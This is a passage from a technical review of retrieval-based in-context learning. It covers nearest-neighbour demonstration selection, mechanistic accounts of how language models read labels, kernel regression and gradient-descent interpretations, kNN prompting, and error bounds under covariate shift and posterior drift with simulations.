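KITE beat plain neighbours by 1.9 points on GPT-4.1, removing about one error in ten, and by 0.9 points on GPT-5.2, removing one in twenty. These gains are small, and somewhat uncertain because each average has a standard error of about 0.6 points with this many queries. On GPT-4.1, BM25 also beat plain neighbours, so KITE's lead over BM25, the simplest baseline, is only 1.2 points.

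Singh and colleagues' results also make the methods look better than they are, because each figure is the best of five kernels. With 5 demonstrations on GPT-4.1, plain nearest-neighbour search averaged 78.6 to 78.8% with any single kernel, but 81.2% in the best-of-five comparison, apparently because the average took the best result on each dataset. A user has to fix one kernel in advance, and KITE depends on that choice more than plain search does. Singh and colleagues recommend the Laplacian kernel, in which similarity falls exponentially with distance, and λ = 0.5.

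The averages also hide large differences between tasks. On GPT-5.2, KITE gained 6.4 points in total across the seven datasets, but 5.2 of those came from QNLI, and it did slightly worse than plain neighbours on two of the others. Every method scored above 99% with the same model on IMDB reviews and on DBPedia, which sorts encyclopedia entries into 14 subjects, so choosing better examples could add less than a point.

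Plain search with a good recent encoder is probably enough when the label follows from what the text is about, or when the language model already gets nearly everything right. On news topics, the clearest case, a trained retriever added about three points with 8 demonstrations, and a decision model added at most about two. The alternatives are worth trying when the label depends on a relation between two texts, on the steps a problem requires, or on small differences in one quality, such as sentiment in SST-5.

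KITE is easy to try because it needs no training and, with small open models, added at most 0.19 seconds per query compared with BM25. Reranking 20 candidates with a decision model takes 20 extra model runs per query unless a smaller network replaces that model. A trained retriever takes the most preparation, and its large gains were measured mainly on GPT-Neo, a model so weak that the retriever did much of the labelling.

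## What the model does with the neighbours' labels

A neighbour vote uses only the neighbours' labels, whichever retriever picks the neighbours. A language model must use more, because in the KATE experiments GPT-3 labelled 92% of film reviews correctly with neighbours whose vote was right only half the time. Roughly, the model takes a weighted vote over the labels in the prompt and adds the result to the answer it would have given with no demonstrations.

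### A weighted vote added to the zero-shot answer

For a query x and demonstrations (x₁, y₁) to (x_k, y_k), this description gives each possible label y a score:

score(y) ≈ log p₀(y | x) + g × Σ wᵢ [yᵢ = y].

Here p₀(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to y in zero-shot use. The bracket is 1 if demonstration i has the label y and 0 otherwise. The weights wᵢ add up to 1, and g sets how much the vote counts against the zero-shot answer. The weights depend on similarity:

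wᵢ = exp(sᵢ / t) / Σ exp(sⱼ / t).

The similarity between the query and demonstration i is sᵢ, and the constant t controls how quickly the weight falls as similarity falls. This way of turning numbers into weights is called the softmax function.

In the shop example, the three nearest messages were B ("delivery", similarity 0.96), D ("refund", 0.936) and A ("refund", 0.8). The weights depend heavily on t.

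| t | Weight of B | Weight of D | Weight of A | Vote for "delivery" | Vote for "refund" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 92% | 8% |
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 37% | 63% |

At t = 0.05 the vote returns the label of the nearest neighbour, B, and the margin is modest only because D is almost as close. At t = 0.5 the weights are nearly equal, and "refund" gets 63%, close to the 67% it would get in a plain majority vote. The winner changes at about t = 0.10. Depending on t, the same formula can copy the nearest label or count all the labels almost equally.

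The zero-shot term can outweigh the vote. Suppose the model gives "refund" a probability of 80% with no demonstrations, because the customer asks for money back. "Refund" then starts with a log-odds lead of log(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39. At t = 0.05 the vote favours "delivery" by 0.205, so "delivery" wins only if g is above 6.8. With g = 4, the model still gives "refund" a probability of 64%.

The formula is an approximation. A real model does many such calculations at once, with different weights in each. The sᵢ are similarities that the model computes itself, not the retriever's cosines, which the model never receives. The formula also leaves out the order of the demonstrations, which affects real models.

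### How a model reads a label

Current language models are transformers, networks that keep a vector for every token and update it in layer after layer. Attention heads, of which each layer has several, move information between tokens. A head computes a key vector k and a value vector v for each token. At the end of the prompt, where the label belongs, it also computes a search vector q. Its output there is

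Σ softmax(q · kⱼ / √d) vⱼ,

where j runs over the tokens and d is the length of the vectors. If the key at a label token describes the text before it, and the value holds the label, this output is a weighted vote over labels.

Small models contain a simple version of this lookup. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it, so that after "A B … A" it predicts "B". In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) removed these heads from small models, and those built only from attention layers lost almost all in-context learning. They considered the evidence for models with other kinds of layer only suggestive. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts later tokens than early ones, which is different from accuracy on labels.

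Labelling needs a looser match than an identical token. *Label Words are Anchors* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) traced how GPT2-XL and GPT-J, with 1.5 and 6 billion weights, label inputs in four classification tasks. Blocking the flow of information from the demonstration texts to the label words in the first five layers changed the models' answers considerably. Blocking it in the last five layers, or blocking randomly chosen other words, had little effect. In the deeper layers, the attention from the end of the prompt to a label word predicted fairly well whether the model would give that label, with a score approaching 0.8 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. So the label words gather information from the demonstrations in the early layers, and the model uses it in the deeper layers to choose a label. Replacing the full demonstrations with the stored vectors of the label words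 made GPT models 1.8 times faster with little loss of accuracy.

Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, measured how much of the benefit of demonstrations comes from the model reading their labels directly. With four demonstrations, Llama 3 8B averaged 68.6% accuracy over six datasets, 17.9 points above its zero-shot accuracy. Cutting every direct connection from the label tokens to the end of the prompt lowered accuracy by 10.2 points, while cutting the same number of random connections lowered it by about 0.1. Direct reading therefore accounts for a little over half of the gain. Some of the rest comes from demonstrations improving the model's encoding of later texts, including the query.

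Gao and Gao (2026) give the most detailed account so far in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*. They studied Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B with invented labels such as "foo" and "bar", so that the answer had to come from the demonstrations. They built pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, and copied internal vectors from one prompt into the other to find which ones carry the difference. Swapping the two labels everywhere reversed the answer, and in Qwen the values at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 carried 86% of the effect. Replacing one demonstration's sentence with a sentence of the other class also shifted the answer, but through the keys. So a label token's value holds the label, and its key holds the class of the sentence before it. About ninety heads in the upper layers then compare the query's class with the keys and copy the labels whose keys match.

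Replacing a sentence with a different one of the same class and length changed the score by only 0.08 nats. A nat is a unit of log-probability, and a lead of 2 nats makes one label about seven times as probable as the other. So these models weight each demonstration's vote largely by whether its class matches the query's, and a sentence's subject and wording matter little once its class is known. The retriever measures similarity differently, and can put two texts close together because both mention parcels. Gao and Gao did not use retrieved neighbours, however, so we cannot tell from their result what happens when a demonstration is almost a copy of the query.

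They also tested the softmax formula, fitting its constants for each head on prompts with twelve demonstrations. On prompts with one demonstration per class, the formula predicted the head's attention to matching labels with a median error of 0.07 in Qwen and 0.04 in Llama. With eighteen demonstrations the median errors rose to 0.15 and 0.13, and the formula nearly always predicted too much attention. Each head seems to divide a roughly fixed amount of attention among the matching labels. One head gave them 0.18 in total when there were six and 0.19 when there were nine.

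Two further findings do not fit a simple vote. The heads hardly read the labels unless some label appears more than once. With invented labels, the models retrieved the right label about 20% of the time when given one demonstration per class, 60 to 80% with two, and 96% with six. About two dozen heads also suppress the label that appeared most recently. Removing these heads nearly tripled the correct label's lead, but left the model biased towards the last label in the prompt.

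Gao and Gao's work also supports adding the vote to the zero-shot answer. In a transformer, the lead of one label over another is the sum of contributions from all the heads and other components, apart from one overall scaling. When the labels were ordinary words, such as class names, the part of the lead that followed the demonstrations came from the heads that read the prompt, and the part that followed the meaning of the words came from elsewhere in the network.

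Researchers disagree about which attention heads matter most. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that removing the 1% of heads with the strongest induction behaviour lowered accuracy substantially, and much more than removing random heads did. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which pass on a compact description of the task that the demonstrations illustrate. When they kept the top 2% of function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models with over a billion weights did about as little harm as removing random ones. They attribute the earlier results to the many heads that belong to both groups. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) also found function-vector heads more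 important for accuracy in all three models it tested.

If Yin and Steinhardt are right, demonstrations mostly help the model identify the task. That would change the formula's first term as well as the vote. The vote matters more when the labels are unfamiliar, because the model then has no other way to link text to labels.

### Kernel regression

Statisticians have used weighted votes of this form since 1964, when Èlizbar Nadaraya and Geoffrey Watson separately proposed what is now called kernel regression. It predicts

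ŷ = Σ yᵢ K(x, xᵢ) / Σ K(x, xᵢ),

where the kernel K measures similarity. Attention has the same form with K(q, k) = exp(q · k / √d), as *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) explains.

Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, tried to show that language models work this way. They assumed that training text comes from hidden Markov models, random processes that move between unobserved states and emit a word from each. Under that assumption, they proved that an ideal Bayesian reasoner's predictions approach kernel regression as the number of demonstrations grows, with a remaining error that depends on how much the task's text differs from the training text. The theorem is about an ideal predictor, so it does not show that any actual transformer does this.

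They tested this with GPT-J on film-review sentences. For each of the model's 448 heads, they computed a vote over the demonstrations' labels, weighting each demonstration by the head's attention to it. The best head's vote matched GPT-J's own answer 89.2% of the time and the true label 86.4% of the time. GPT-J was right 89.6% of the time, and two classifiers with those accuracies and unrelated errors would agree about 79% of the time. The best head agreed with GPT-J more often than that, but picking the best of 448 heads overstates the match.

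The accuracy of kernel regression depends heavily on the weights. In Han and colleagues' tests, it labelled 78.9% of the film-review sentences correctly when the similarities came from the best attention head, but only 50.3%, which is chance, when they came from a standard sentence encoder. The general reason, according to *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025), is that classical kernel regression uses plain distance between inputs, while attention learns from the answers which differences matter.

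Han and colleagues acknowledge that kernel regression cannot explain why the order of demonstrations matters, since a weighted average is the same in any order. Cho and colleagues make the same objection. Kernel regression also fails to explain why models often cope well with random labels. The zero-shot term may account for much of this resistance, because wrong labels in the prompt change only the vote.

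A model can label inputs correctly by lookup, without working out the rule behind the labels. In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) showed 100 or 200 examples generated from known rules to four models with 24 to 72 billion weights. The models often labelled new inputs correctly but stated the rule wrongly, typically by including attributes that had no effect on the label. This is consistent with lookup, although the models might instead have used a rule they could not state.

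### The gradient-descent account

Ordinary training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's weights in the direction that reduces its errors. Some researchers argue that a transformer does something similar while it reads the demonstrations. In their account, its layers fit a small temporary model to the demonstrations without changing the network's own weights.

For a linear model, a single step of this is also a weighted vote. Let the prediction be w · x, with w starting at zero, and let the error be ½ Σ (yᵢ − w · xᵢ)². One step of size η gives w = η Σ yᵢ xᵢ, and the prediction for the query is

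w · x = η Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x),

so each label counts in proportion to its similarity to the query. In the shop example, write "refund" as +1 and "delivery" as −1. The three neighbours give 0.936 + 0.8 − 0.96 = 0.776, times η, which means "refund". If the steps continue until the error stops falling, however, the prediction is −0.21, which means "delivery". Later steps respond to the errors that remain, and a vote has no such correction. This is the main difference between the two accounts.

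Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026), in *The Alchemy of Thought*, review the evidence. In 2023 Akyürek and colleagues proved that transformers can carry out gradient descent for linear models, and von Oswald and colleagues related the training of transformers on simple tasks to gradient-based learning. Dai and colleagues compared in-context learning with fine-tuning and interpreted the two as related. Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that rare examples influence language models more than common ones, as one would expect if the learning responds to errors.

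The critics mostly question whether these results carry over to real language models. Deutch and colleagues (2024) found problems with Dai and colleagues' measures and baselines, and only a weak correlation between in-context learning and gradient descent. Shen and colleagues (2024) showed that the hand-built weights in the theoretical work have different properties from those of real models. Fu and colleagues (2024) found that transformers solve linear regression more like Newton's method, which also uses the curvature of the error and needs far fewer steps than gradient descent. Han and colleagues add that the constructions mostly assume linear tasks and inputs one token long. Cho and colleagues argue that in-context learning is fairly robust to wrong labels, while gradient descent is fragile.

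### What a single layer can compute

Even if attention is a vote, a transformer with one attention layer and two labels cannot always reproduce the k-nearest-neighbour rule, which gives equal votes to the k nearest examples and none to the rest. Earlier work had shown that such a network can learn the case k = 1 by putting nearly all its attention on the nearest example. In *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction ...*, Wu and Cao (2026) proved that it cannot reproduce the rule in a single pass for odd k of 3 or more, provided that the prompt has at least k + 2 examples. Whatever its weights, some set of examples makes it give the wrong answer, even when the examples lie at clearly different distances from the query.

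The softmax makes it difficult to weight the first three neighbours evenly and exclude the rest. If t is small enough to exclude the fourth neighbour, the first outweighs the second and third. Raising t to even out the first three also gives weight to the fourth and all the others.

The same network succeeds if it can write intermediate steps before its answer, as models do in chain-of-thought reasoning. At each step it attends to the nearest unused example, adds that example's label to a running total, and records which example it used. This record lowers the example's score by 2 at later steps. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so a used example then scores below every unused one. With the shop's messages, the first step picks B, and the total is −1. B's score drops from 0.96 to −1.04, so the second step picks D, and the total becomes 0. The third step picks A, and the total of +1 means "refund",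 as the majority rule requires.

Wu and Cao also proved that gradient descent starting from zero can find these weights, even though the training covers only the first step. They simplified the network, fixed some of its weights in advance, and fed it ready-made vectors instead of text. Commercial models have many layers, so the proof does not show that they fail at such counting in one pass, or that they count this way when they write out their reasoning.

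### Comparing models with a vote over the same neighbours

A more direct test is to give a language model and a neighbour vote the same neighbours and compare their answers. Narnoli and Surdeanu did this with GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-7B-Chat. For each test input, Sentence-BERT retrieved the 1, 10, 20 or 30 nearest training examples. The models received these examples as demonstrations, and the neighbour vote used their labels. For each input, Narnoli and Surdeanu also trained a new logistic regression, a simple classifier that gradient descent can fit, on only those examples. When there was one neighbour, the logistic regression had only one example to learn from, so it copied that neighbour's label.

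The six datasets have between 872 and 1,655 test inputs each. AG News has four news topics and News Category has ten. Texts are labelled as written by a person or a machine in AuTexTification, and as offensive or not in Implicit Prompts. SST-2 has film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. The dataset that Narnoli and Surdeanu call SemEval-2019 has social media posts labelled positive, negative, neutral or irrelevant. The table gives accuracy at k = 10. Its last column gives the agreement between GPT-4o-mini's labels and the vote's as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical labels.

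| Dataset | Neighbour vote | Logistic regression | GPT-4o-mini | Llama | Qwen | Kappa, GPT-4o-mini and vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| News Category | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| AuTexTification | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| Implicit Prompts | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| SST-2 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
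| SemEval-2019 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.30 |

On AG News all five methods are about equally accurate, and GPT-4o-mini mostly gives the same labels as the vote. On SST-2 the language models are about 20 points ahead, because a neighbour about the same film can easily have the opposite sentiment. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy there was 0.92 with 1, 10, 20 and 30 neighbours. On SemEval-2019 its accuracy rose from 0.58 with one neighbour to 0.74 with thirty, while the vote's accuracy never passed 0.48.

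The model and the vote can be about equally accurate and still label inputs differently. On AuTexTification, where neither does well, GPT-4o-mini scores 0.58 and the vote scores 0.59, but the kappa between them is only 0.09, so their guesses are mostly unrelated.

How often the model matches the neighbours' vote also depends on whether the neighbours all have the same label. On AG News, all ten did for 49% of inputs, and GPT-4o-mini gave that label for 99.4% of them. When the neighbours disagreed, it matched the vote on only 82% of inputs. On SST-2, the neighbours were unanimous for 26% of inputs, and GPT-4o-mini gave the other label for about one in eight of these. The formula allows for this, since a strong zero-shot term can outweigh a unanimous vote.

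Narnoli and Surdeanu attribute the differences between datasets to how relevant the retrieved examples are. One annotator judged whether each retrieved example was relevant to its input, for 50 inputs per dataset, and a second annotator checked a small part of these judgements. For GPT-4o-mini, the correlation between a dataset's average relevance and the model's agreement with the vote (kappa) was 0.56 at k = 1, 0.73 at k = 10 and 0.80 at k = 20. They conclude that models behave like a vote when the examples are relevant, and otherwise rely on what they learned in training.

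The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Each correlation rests on only six datasets, so it has to exceed 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. Implicit Prompts is a clear exception, with high relevance but a kappa of only 0.33 in the table. Narnoli and Surdeanu also compared each model's zero-shot labels with its labels when it saw ten poor examples. If the models were falling back on their training, the two sets of labels should match. Kappa exceeded 0.6 in only 7 of 18 cases, although Narnoli and Surdeanu describe agreement in the vast majority as substantial or better. For GPT-4o-mini on SemEval-2019, kappa was 0.13, so poor examples were changing its answers.

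Narnoli and Surdeanu's claim that in-context learning is closer to a vote than to gradient descent is weaker still. At k = 10, on 50 inputs per dataset, GPT-4o-mini's average kappa was 0.49 with the vote and 0.48 with logistic regression, and on two datasets it was higher with logistic regression. The classifiers also had different inputs, word counts for logistic regression and embeddings for the vote. Narnoli and Surdeanu note that a more complex classifier trained by gradient descent might match the models better.

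Adding the similarity scores to the prompt usually changed accuracy by a few points or less, although Qwen's accuracy on Implicit Prompts rose from 0.50 to 0.71. The small changes are what one would expect if a model computes its own similarities.

They advise replacing the language model with a vote among the neighbours' labels when the retrieved examples are relevant, because a vote is far cheaper. That works for AG News, but on News Category, which also has a high relevance score, GPT-4o-mini was five points more accurate than the vote, so a user should check on labelled data before switching. All three models are small and several generations old. A stronger model has a better zero-shot answer to add to the vote, so its advantage over the vote on tasks such as SST-2 is probably at least as large.

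### Voting outside the prompt

When the neighbours' labels are in the prompt, the model's weights determine the balance between their vote and the zero-shot answer. Some methods count the vote outside the prompt, where the user can control the balance. These methods also find neighbours using the model's output or internal vectors, so they need no separate encoder.

In *kNN Prompting*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) divide the labelled examples into a few demonstrations and a larger set of anchors.

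1. For each anchor, the model reads the fixed demonstrations followed by the anchor without its label. The method stores the probability that the model gives to every word in its vocabulary as the next word, along with the anchor's true label.
2. The model reads the query after the same demonstrations, which gives another list of probabilities p.
3. The method compares p with each stored list kᵢ by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(v) log( p(v) / kᵢ(v) ), where v runs over the vocabulary. It is 0 when the lists are identical.
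4. The three anchors with the smallest divergence vote on the label.

Comparing the model's probabilities for a new message with its probabilities for labelled anchors corrects for a bias towards one label. Suppose a model gives "refund" about 90% for messages that ask for refunds and about 60% for messages about deliveries. Its most likely label is "refund" for both. A new message with 62% for "refund" has a divergence of 0.001 from a delivery anchor at 60% and 0.28 from a refund anchor at 90%, so the vote returns "delivery".

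With GPT2-XL and 8 labelled examples per class, the method averaged 77.1% accuracy across six tasks. Ordinary in-context learning with random demonstrations averaged 63.3%, and the better of two methods that correct the model's bias averaged 70.1%. Using only the probabilities of the label words gave 72.9%, so the probabilities of other words also carry useful information. With 2 examples per class, the method averaged 66.6%, against 67.5% for the better correction method.

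The gain over ordinary prompting was smaller for larger models. With 128 examples per class across ten tasks, it was 17.0 points for a model with 0.8 billion weights and 5.2 points for one with 30 billion. Xu and colleagues also compared the method with retrieving neighbours into the prompt, and found that retrieval did much worse on GPT2-XL. However, the models they used accepted only about 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, so few demonstrations fit in the prompt. The method also needs the full list of probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide.

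Nie, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Few-Shot Performance of Language Models via Nearest Neighbor Calibration*, write down the mixture explicitly:

p(y | x) = λ p_model(y | x) + (1 − λ) p_vote(y | x).

Each neighbour's share of p_vote is proportional to exp(−d² / τ), where d is the distance between its vector and the query's, and τ has the same role as t. The model computes these vectors at the position where the label belongs. The user chooses λ using labelled data. In the shop example, with λ = 0.5, if the model gives "refund" 80% and the vote gives it 40%, the combined probability is 60%.

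Nie and colleagues tested RoBERTa-large with 16 examples per class. Across six single-sentence tasks, ordinary in-context learning was right 68.6% of the time. A vote over the model's internal vectors was right 78.7% of the time, and mixing in the model's stated answer raised this by only 0.6 points, to 79.3%. Adding two small trained networks, one to choose how many neighbours to use and one to reshape the vectors, raised it to 81.4%, about the same as the best method that trains the language model's weights. The full method gained most over ordinary in-context learning on SUBJ, where the task is to tell subjective sentences from objective ones. Accuracy there rose from 51.2%, which is near chance, to 90.5%.

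The model's internal vectors therefore separated the two kinds of sentence well, even though its choice of label word did not. Cho and colleagues found a similar gap in the much larger Llama 3 70B. With four demonstrations, its label words were right 66.2% of the time, while a classifier that picks the class whose average is nearest to the final internal vector was right 83.2% of the time. Computing those averages took 256 labelled inputs, far more than the four in the prompt.

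## Why near labels lower the error, and what a mismatched pool costs

In the experiments described so far, nearest neighbours usually beat random demonstrations, but by widely varying amounts, and they sometimes did worse. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning*, use statistical theory to work out how large the gain should be and when to expect a loss. To calculate the error, they treat the language model as a neighbour vote over the demonstrations in its prompt. This leaves out the model's zero-shot answer, which matters later in this section.

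### Two ways a pool can differ from the queries

Zhu and colleagues write m for the pool size and n for the context size, which is the number of demonstrations in the prompt (k in earlier sections). They assume the pool comes from one source and the queries from another, and the two sources can differ in two ways.

Under covariate shift, the pool and the new inputs contain different mixes of inputs, but the same input would get the same label in both. Suppose the shop built its pool in December, when most messages were about late parcels, and now receives mostly refund requests. The old labels are still right, but fewer of them are on messages like the new ones. KATE's transfer from SST-2 to IMDB was mostly covariate shift, since SST-2's short fragments look different from IMDB's full-length reviews but "positive" means the same for both.

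Under posterior drift, the correct label for the same input changes. If the shop used to send "late parcel, money back please" to the delivery desk and now sends it to the refund desk, the pool's label for that message is out of date.

Let η(x) be the probability that input x has the label "refund". It can be strictly between 0 and 1 because people label similar messages differently. The best possible rule answers "refund" whenever η(x) for the queries is at least one half. Even this rule makes mistakes, so we compare methods by their excess error, which is a method's error rate minus the best rule's.

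### Why retrieved labels count for more

Two assumptions describe how hard the task is. Smoothness, with exponent α, limits how fast η changes. If a region around x holds a share s of all inputs, the average of η over that region differs from η(x) by at most a constant times s^α. The margin condition, with exponent β, limits the share of queries with η within t of one half to a constant times t^β. The argument below sets α = β = 1 and ignores the constants.

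1. Suppose j labels vote, all from inputs very similar to the query. By chance, the share of "refund" among them varies by about 1/√j, so the vote is unreliable only if η is within about 1/√j of one half.
2. About 1/√j of the queries are that close. A wrong answer there adds only about 1/√j to the error, because the two labels are almost equally likely. The excess error is the product, 1/j.
3. Most random demonstrations are far from the query. The j nearest of n random ones are spread over a share j/n of all inputs, so their average η is off by about j/n. A larger j reduces the effect of chance but brings in less similar inputs. The two errors balance when j/n = 1/√j, which gives j = n^(2/3) and an excess error of n^(−2/3).
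4. Retrieved demonstrations are all near the query if the pool is large enough. All n can vote, and the excess error is 1/n.

With 64 random demonstrations, only the nearest 16 should vote, and the excess error is about 1/16, compared with about 1/64 for 64 retrieved demonstrations.

For other exponents, the random bound is n^(−α(β+1)/(2α+1)) and the retrieved bound is n^(−(β+1)/2). Kamalika Chaudhuri and Sanjoy Dasgupta proved the random rate in 2014, and according to *Minimax rates for cost-sensitive learning on manifolds with approximate nearest neighbours* (2018), it is the best possible under these conditions. The retrieved rate does not depend on α, so retrieval's advantage grows as η becomes rougher.

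The pool must be large enough for step 4 to hold. The n nearest of its m items cover a share n/m of the inputs, which must not exceed the chance variation, 1/√n. So m must be at least about n^(3/2), which is 512 for n = 64. A pool larger than that brings the neighbours closer but leaves the chance variation among the 64 labels unchanged, so the bound stops improving.

The comparison matches the number of demonstrations but not the number of labels. An ordinary neighbour vote with 512 labelled examples would do best with 512^(2/3) = 64 neighbours, and its excess error would be about 1/64. Retrieval therefore lets a prompt with room for 64 demonstrations use all the information in 512 labels, but it adds no information beyond those labels. It doesn't help someone who has only 64 labelled examples and room for all of them in the prompt.

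The threshold of n^(3/2) also assumes α = 1, which is optimistic for text. If η changes at a steady rate in every direction of a D-dimensional space, α is about 1/D, and the required pool grows to n^(1 + D/2). With D = 10 and n = 64, that is 64^6, or about 69 billion examples. Embeddings have many more than 10 coordinates, although the texts of a single task may vary along far fewer dimensions than the embedding has. The need for such large pools may partly explain why GPT-3's scores on Natural Questions in the KATE experiments still rose with pool size when the pool already held tens of thousands of questions.

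### Earlier analyses with linear models

Two earlier studies analysed retrieved demonstrations with a different model of the task, in which the label is a weighted sum of the input's d coordinates plus noise. The hidden weights are the same for the query and every demonstration.

In *Fine-grained Analysis of In-context Linear Estimation*, Li, Rawat and Oymak (2024) studied demonstrations whose inputs each have correlation r with the query. They proved that, for small r and large input dimension d, a single layer of simplified attention does about as well with these as with r²d + 1 times as many random demonstrations. This is roughly because predicting the query's label only requires knowing the weights along the query's direction. A random input has about 1/d of its squared length in that direction, while an input with correlation r has about r² + 1/d, which is r²d + 1 times as much. In their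 simulations d was 20, so a correlation of 0.22 doubles the effective number of demonstrations. With 20 noiseless demonstrations, that lowers the squared error from about half of the label's variance to about a third.

Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation as Noisy In-Context Learning*, treat each retrieved input as the query plus a random offset and allow retrieved examples to have noisier labels. In this model, retrieval has a limit that random demonstrations don't. Lad and Hao (2026), in *Retrieval-Guided Fine-Tuning as Noisy Estimation*, describe the limit as a number of examples, on the order of d^(1/(2q)) if the noise grows like i^q, where i is an example's rank by closeness. For d = 100 and q = 1, that is about 10, up to a constant.

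Lad and Hao studied training on retrieved examples instead of putting them in a prompt. They found that the error of an estimator that weights all examples equally grows without limit as it includes more distant ones, while ordinary least squares keeps improving. So distant examples do the most harm when they count as much as near ones. Language models do not weight demonstrations equally, which should partly protect them.

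Because the hidden weights are shared, these linear models can represent covariate shift but not posterior drift. Zhu and colleagues mainly add the possibility that the pool's labels are wrong for the queries.

### The price of posterior drift

For each input, Zhu and colleagues compare how strongly the pool and the queries favour a label. The relative signal strength is

(η_pool(x) − ½) / (η_query(x) − ½),

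or zero if the two favour opposite labels. If 90% of queries like x should get "refund" and 70% of the pool items like x have that label, the strength is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. If only 40% of those pool items have it, the strength is zero.

Choose a threshold κ. Let ε be the share of queries where the strength is below κ, and let λ be the largest factor by which any kind of input is more or less common among the queries than in the pool. With β = 1 and a large enough pool, the bound for retrieved demonstrations becomes

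excess error ≤ ε + C × (λ² / κ²) × (1/n),

where C is a constant. If λ = 2, the last term is four times as large, and four times as many neighbours bring it back down. The same holds for κ = 0.5, since a vote with half the lead needs four times as many voters to be equally reliable. Random label errors in the pool mostly have this effect, because they weaken the majority without reversing it.

More neighbours do not reduce ε. Where the pool favours the wrong label, showing more neighbours makes that label more certain to win the vote. The error from random demonstrations with labels from the right source has no ε term, so it keeps falling as n grows.

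Some excess error from a mismatched pool is unavoidable. Suppose a share ε of the shop's messages ask about both a late parcel and a refund, and the old clerks labelled half of these "refund" and half "delivery". The shop now gives them all the same label, but the pool doesn't show which of the two it is. Any method that learns only from the pool therefore gives the same answers under either rule. Each answer is wrong under at least one rule, so under one of the rules the method gets at least half of these messages wrong, and its excess error is at least ε/2. With ε = 10%, that is at least 5 percentage points, however large the pool and however many neighbours the prompt contains.

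The proof covers methods that learn about the labels only from the pool, so it does not apply when the prompt states the new rule or includes a few recently labelled messages. A language model's zero-shot answer can also help if the model already leans towards the right label, though no fixed leaning is right in both cases. *A note on k-NN gating in RAG* (Biau and Boyer) derives the best balance for each query between a model's own prediction and the retrieved evidence, including when the queries do not match the stored examples. In the weighted-vote formula of the previous section, the corresponding step is to lower g, the weight of the vote, wherever the pool is unreliable, but an ordinary prompt does not indicate where that is.

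### Simulations

Zhu and colleagues tested the bounds on inputs that are single numbers between −1 and 1. The probability of label 1 rises and falls in four waves across that range, and the labels are so noisy that even the best rule is wrong 34.7% of the time. They used a neighbour vote and TabPFN, a neural network that labels table rows from labelled rows in its input, with its weights unchanged. The pool had 100,000 examples, with no shift or drift. The table gives excess error in percentage points.

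| Demonstrations | Vote, random | Vote, retrieved | TabPFN, random | TabPFN, retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12.8 | 2.3 | 15.1 | 4.0 |
| 64 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 10.3 | 1.8 |
| 256 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 0.7 |
| 1,024 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

When the number of demonstrations increases from 16 to 256, the bounds shrink by a factor of 6.3 for random demonstrations and 16 for retrieved ones. The vote's excess error fell by factors of about 6 and 12, which is close to the bounds given the rounding. TabPFN's fell by factors of about 4 and 6, so the theory matches the vote much better than it matches TabPFN, a network that learns in context.

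When Zhu and colleagues made η much rougher, the excess error with 256 random demonstrations rose from 2.0 to 10.4 points for the vote and from 3.6 to 8.0 for TabPFN. With 256 retrieved demonstrations, it stayed below one point for both.

Retrieval helped less in a separate simulation with 16 coordinates, noise-free labels and a pool of 20,000 examples. TabPFN's error was 46.8% with 4 random demonstrations and 13.9% with 4 retrieved ones. With 256, the errors were 6.7% and 6.2%.

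A test of the pool-size threshold fixed the number of demonstrations, n, at 64 and varied the pool size, m. The vote's excess error was 14.0 points with a pool of 128, 10.9 with 256, 1.9 with 512 and 0.9 with 1,024, and stayed between 0.7 and 0.8 up to 16,384. Random demonstrations gave 7.9 points, so retrieval from the two smallest pools was worse than random choice. The drop at 512 matches n^(3/2) = 512, but the theory leaves the constant open, and the waves offer a simpler explanation. In a pool of 256, the 64 nearest items cover a quarter of the range, which is one full wave, so the two labels roughly cancel out. In a pool of 512, they cover only half a wave.

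Zhu and colleagues studied posterior drift by reversing the pool's preferred label on a fraction ε of the inputs. The table gives the vote's excess error in points.

| Share of inputs with reversed labels | Retrieved, n = 16 | Retrieved, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.2 | 7.3 | 6.0 |
| 0.4 | 12.4 | 12.0 |
| 0.5 | 15.1 | 15.0 |
| Random demonstrations with correct labels | 12.8 | 1.8 |

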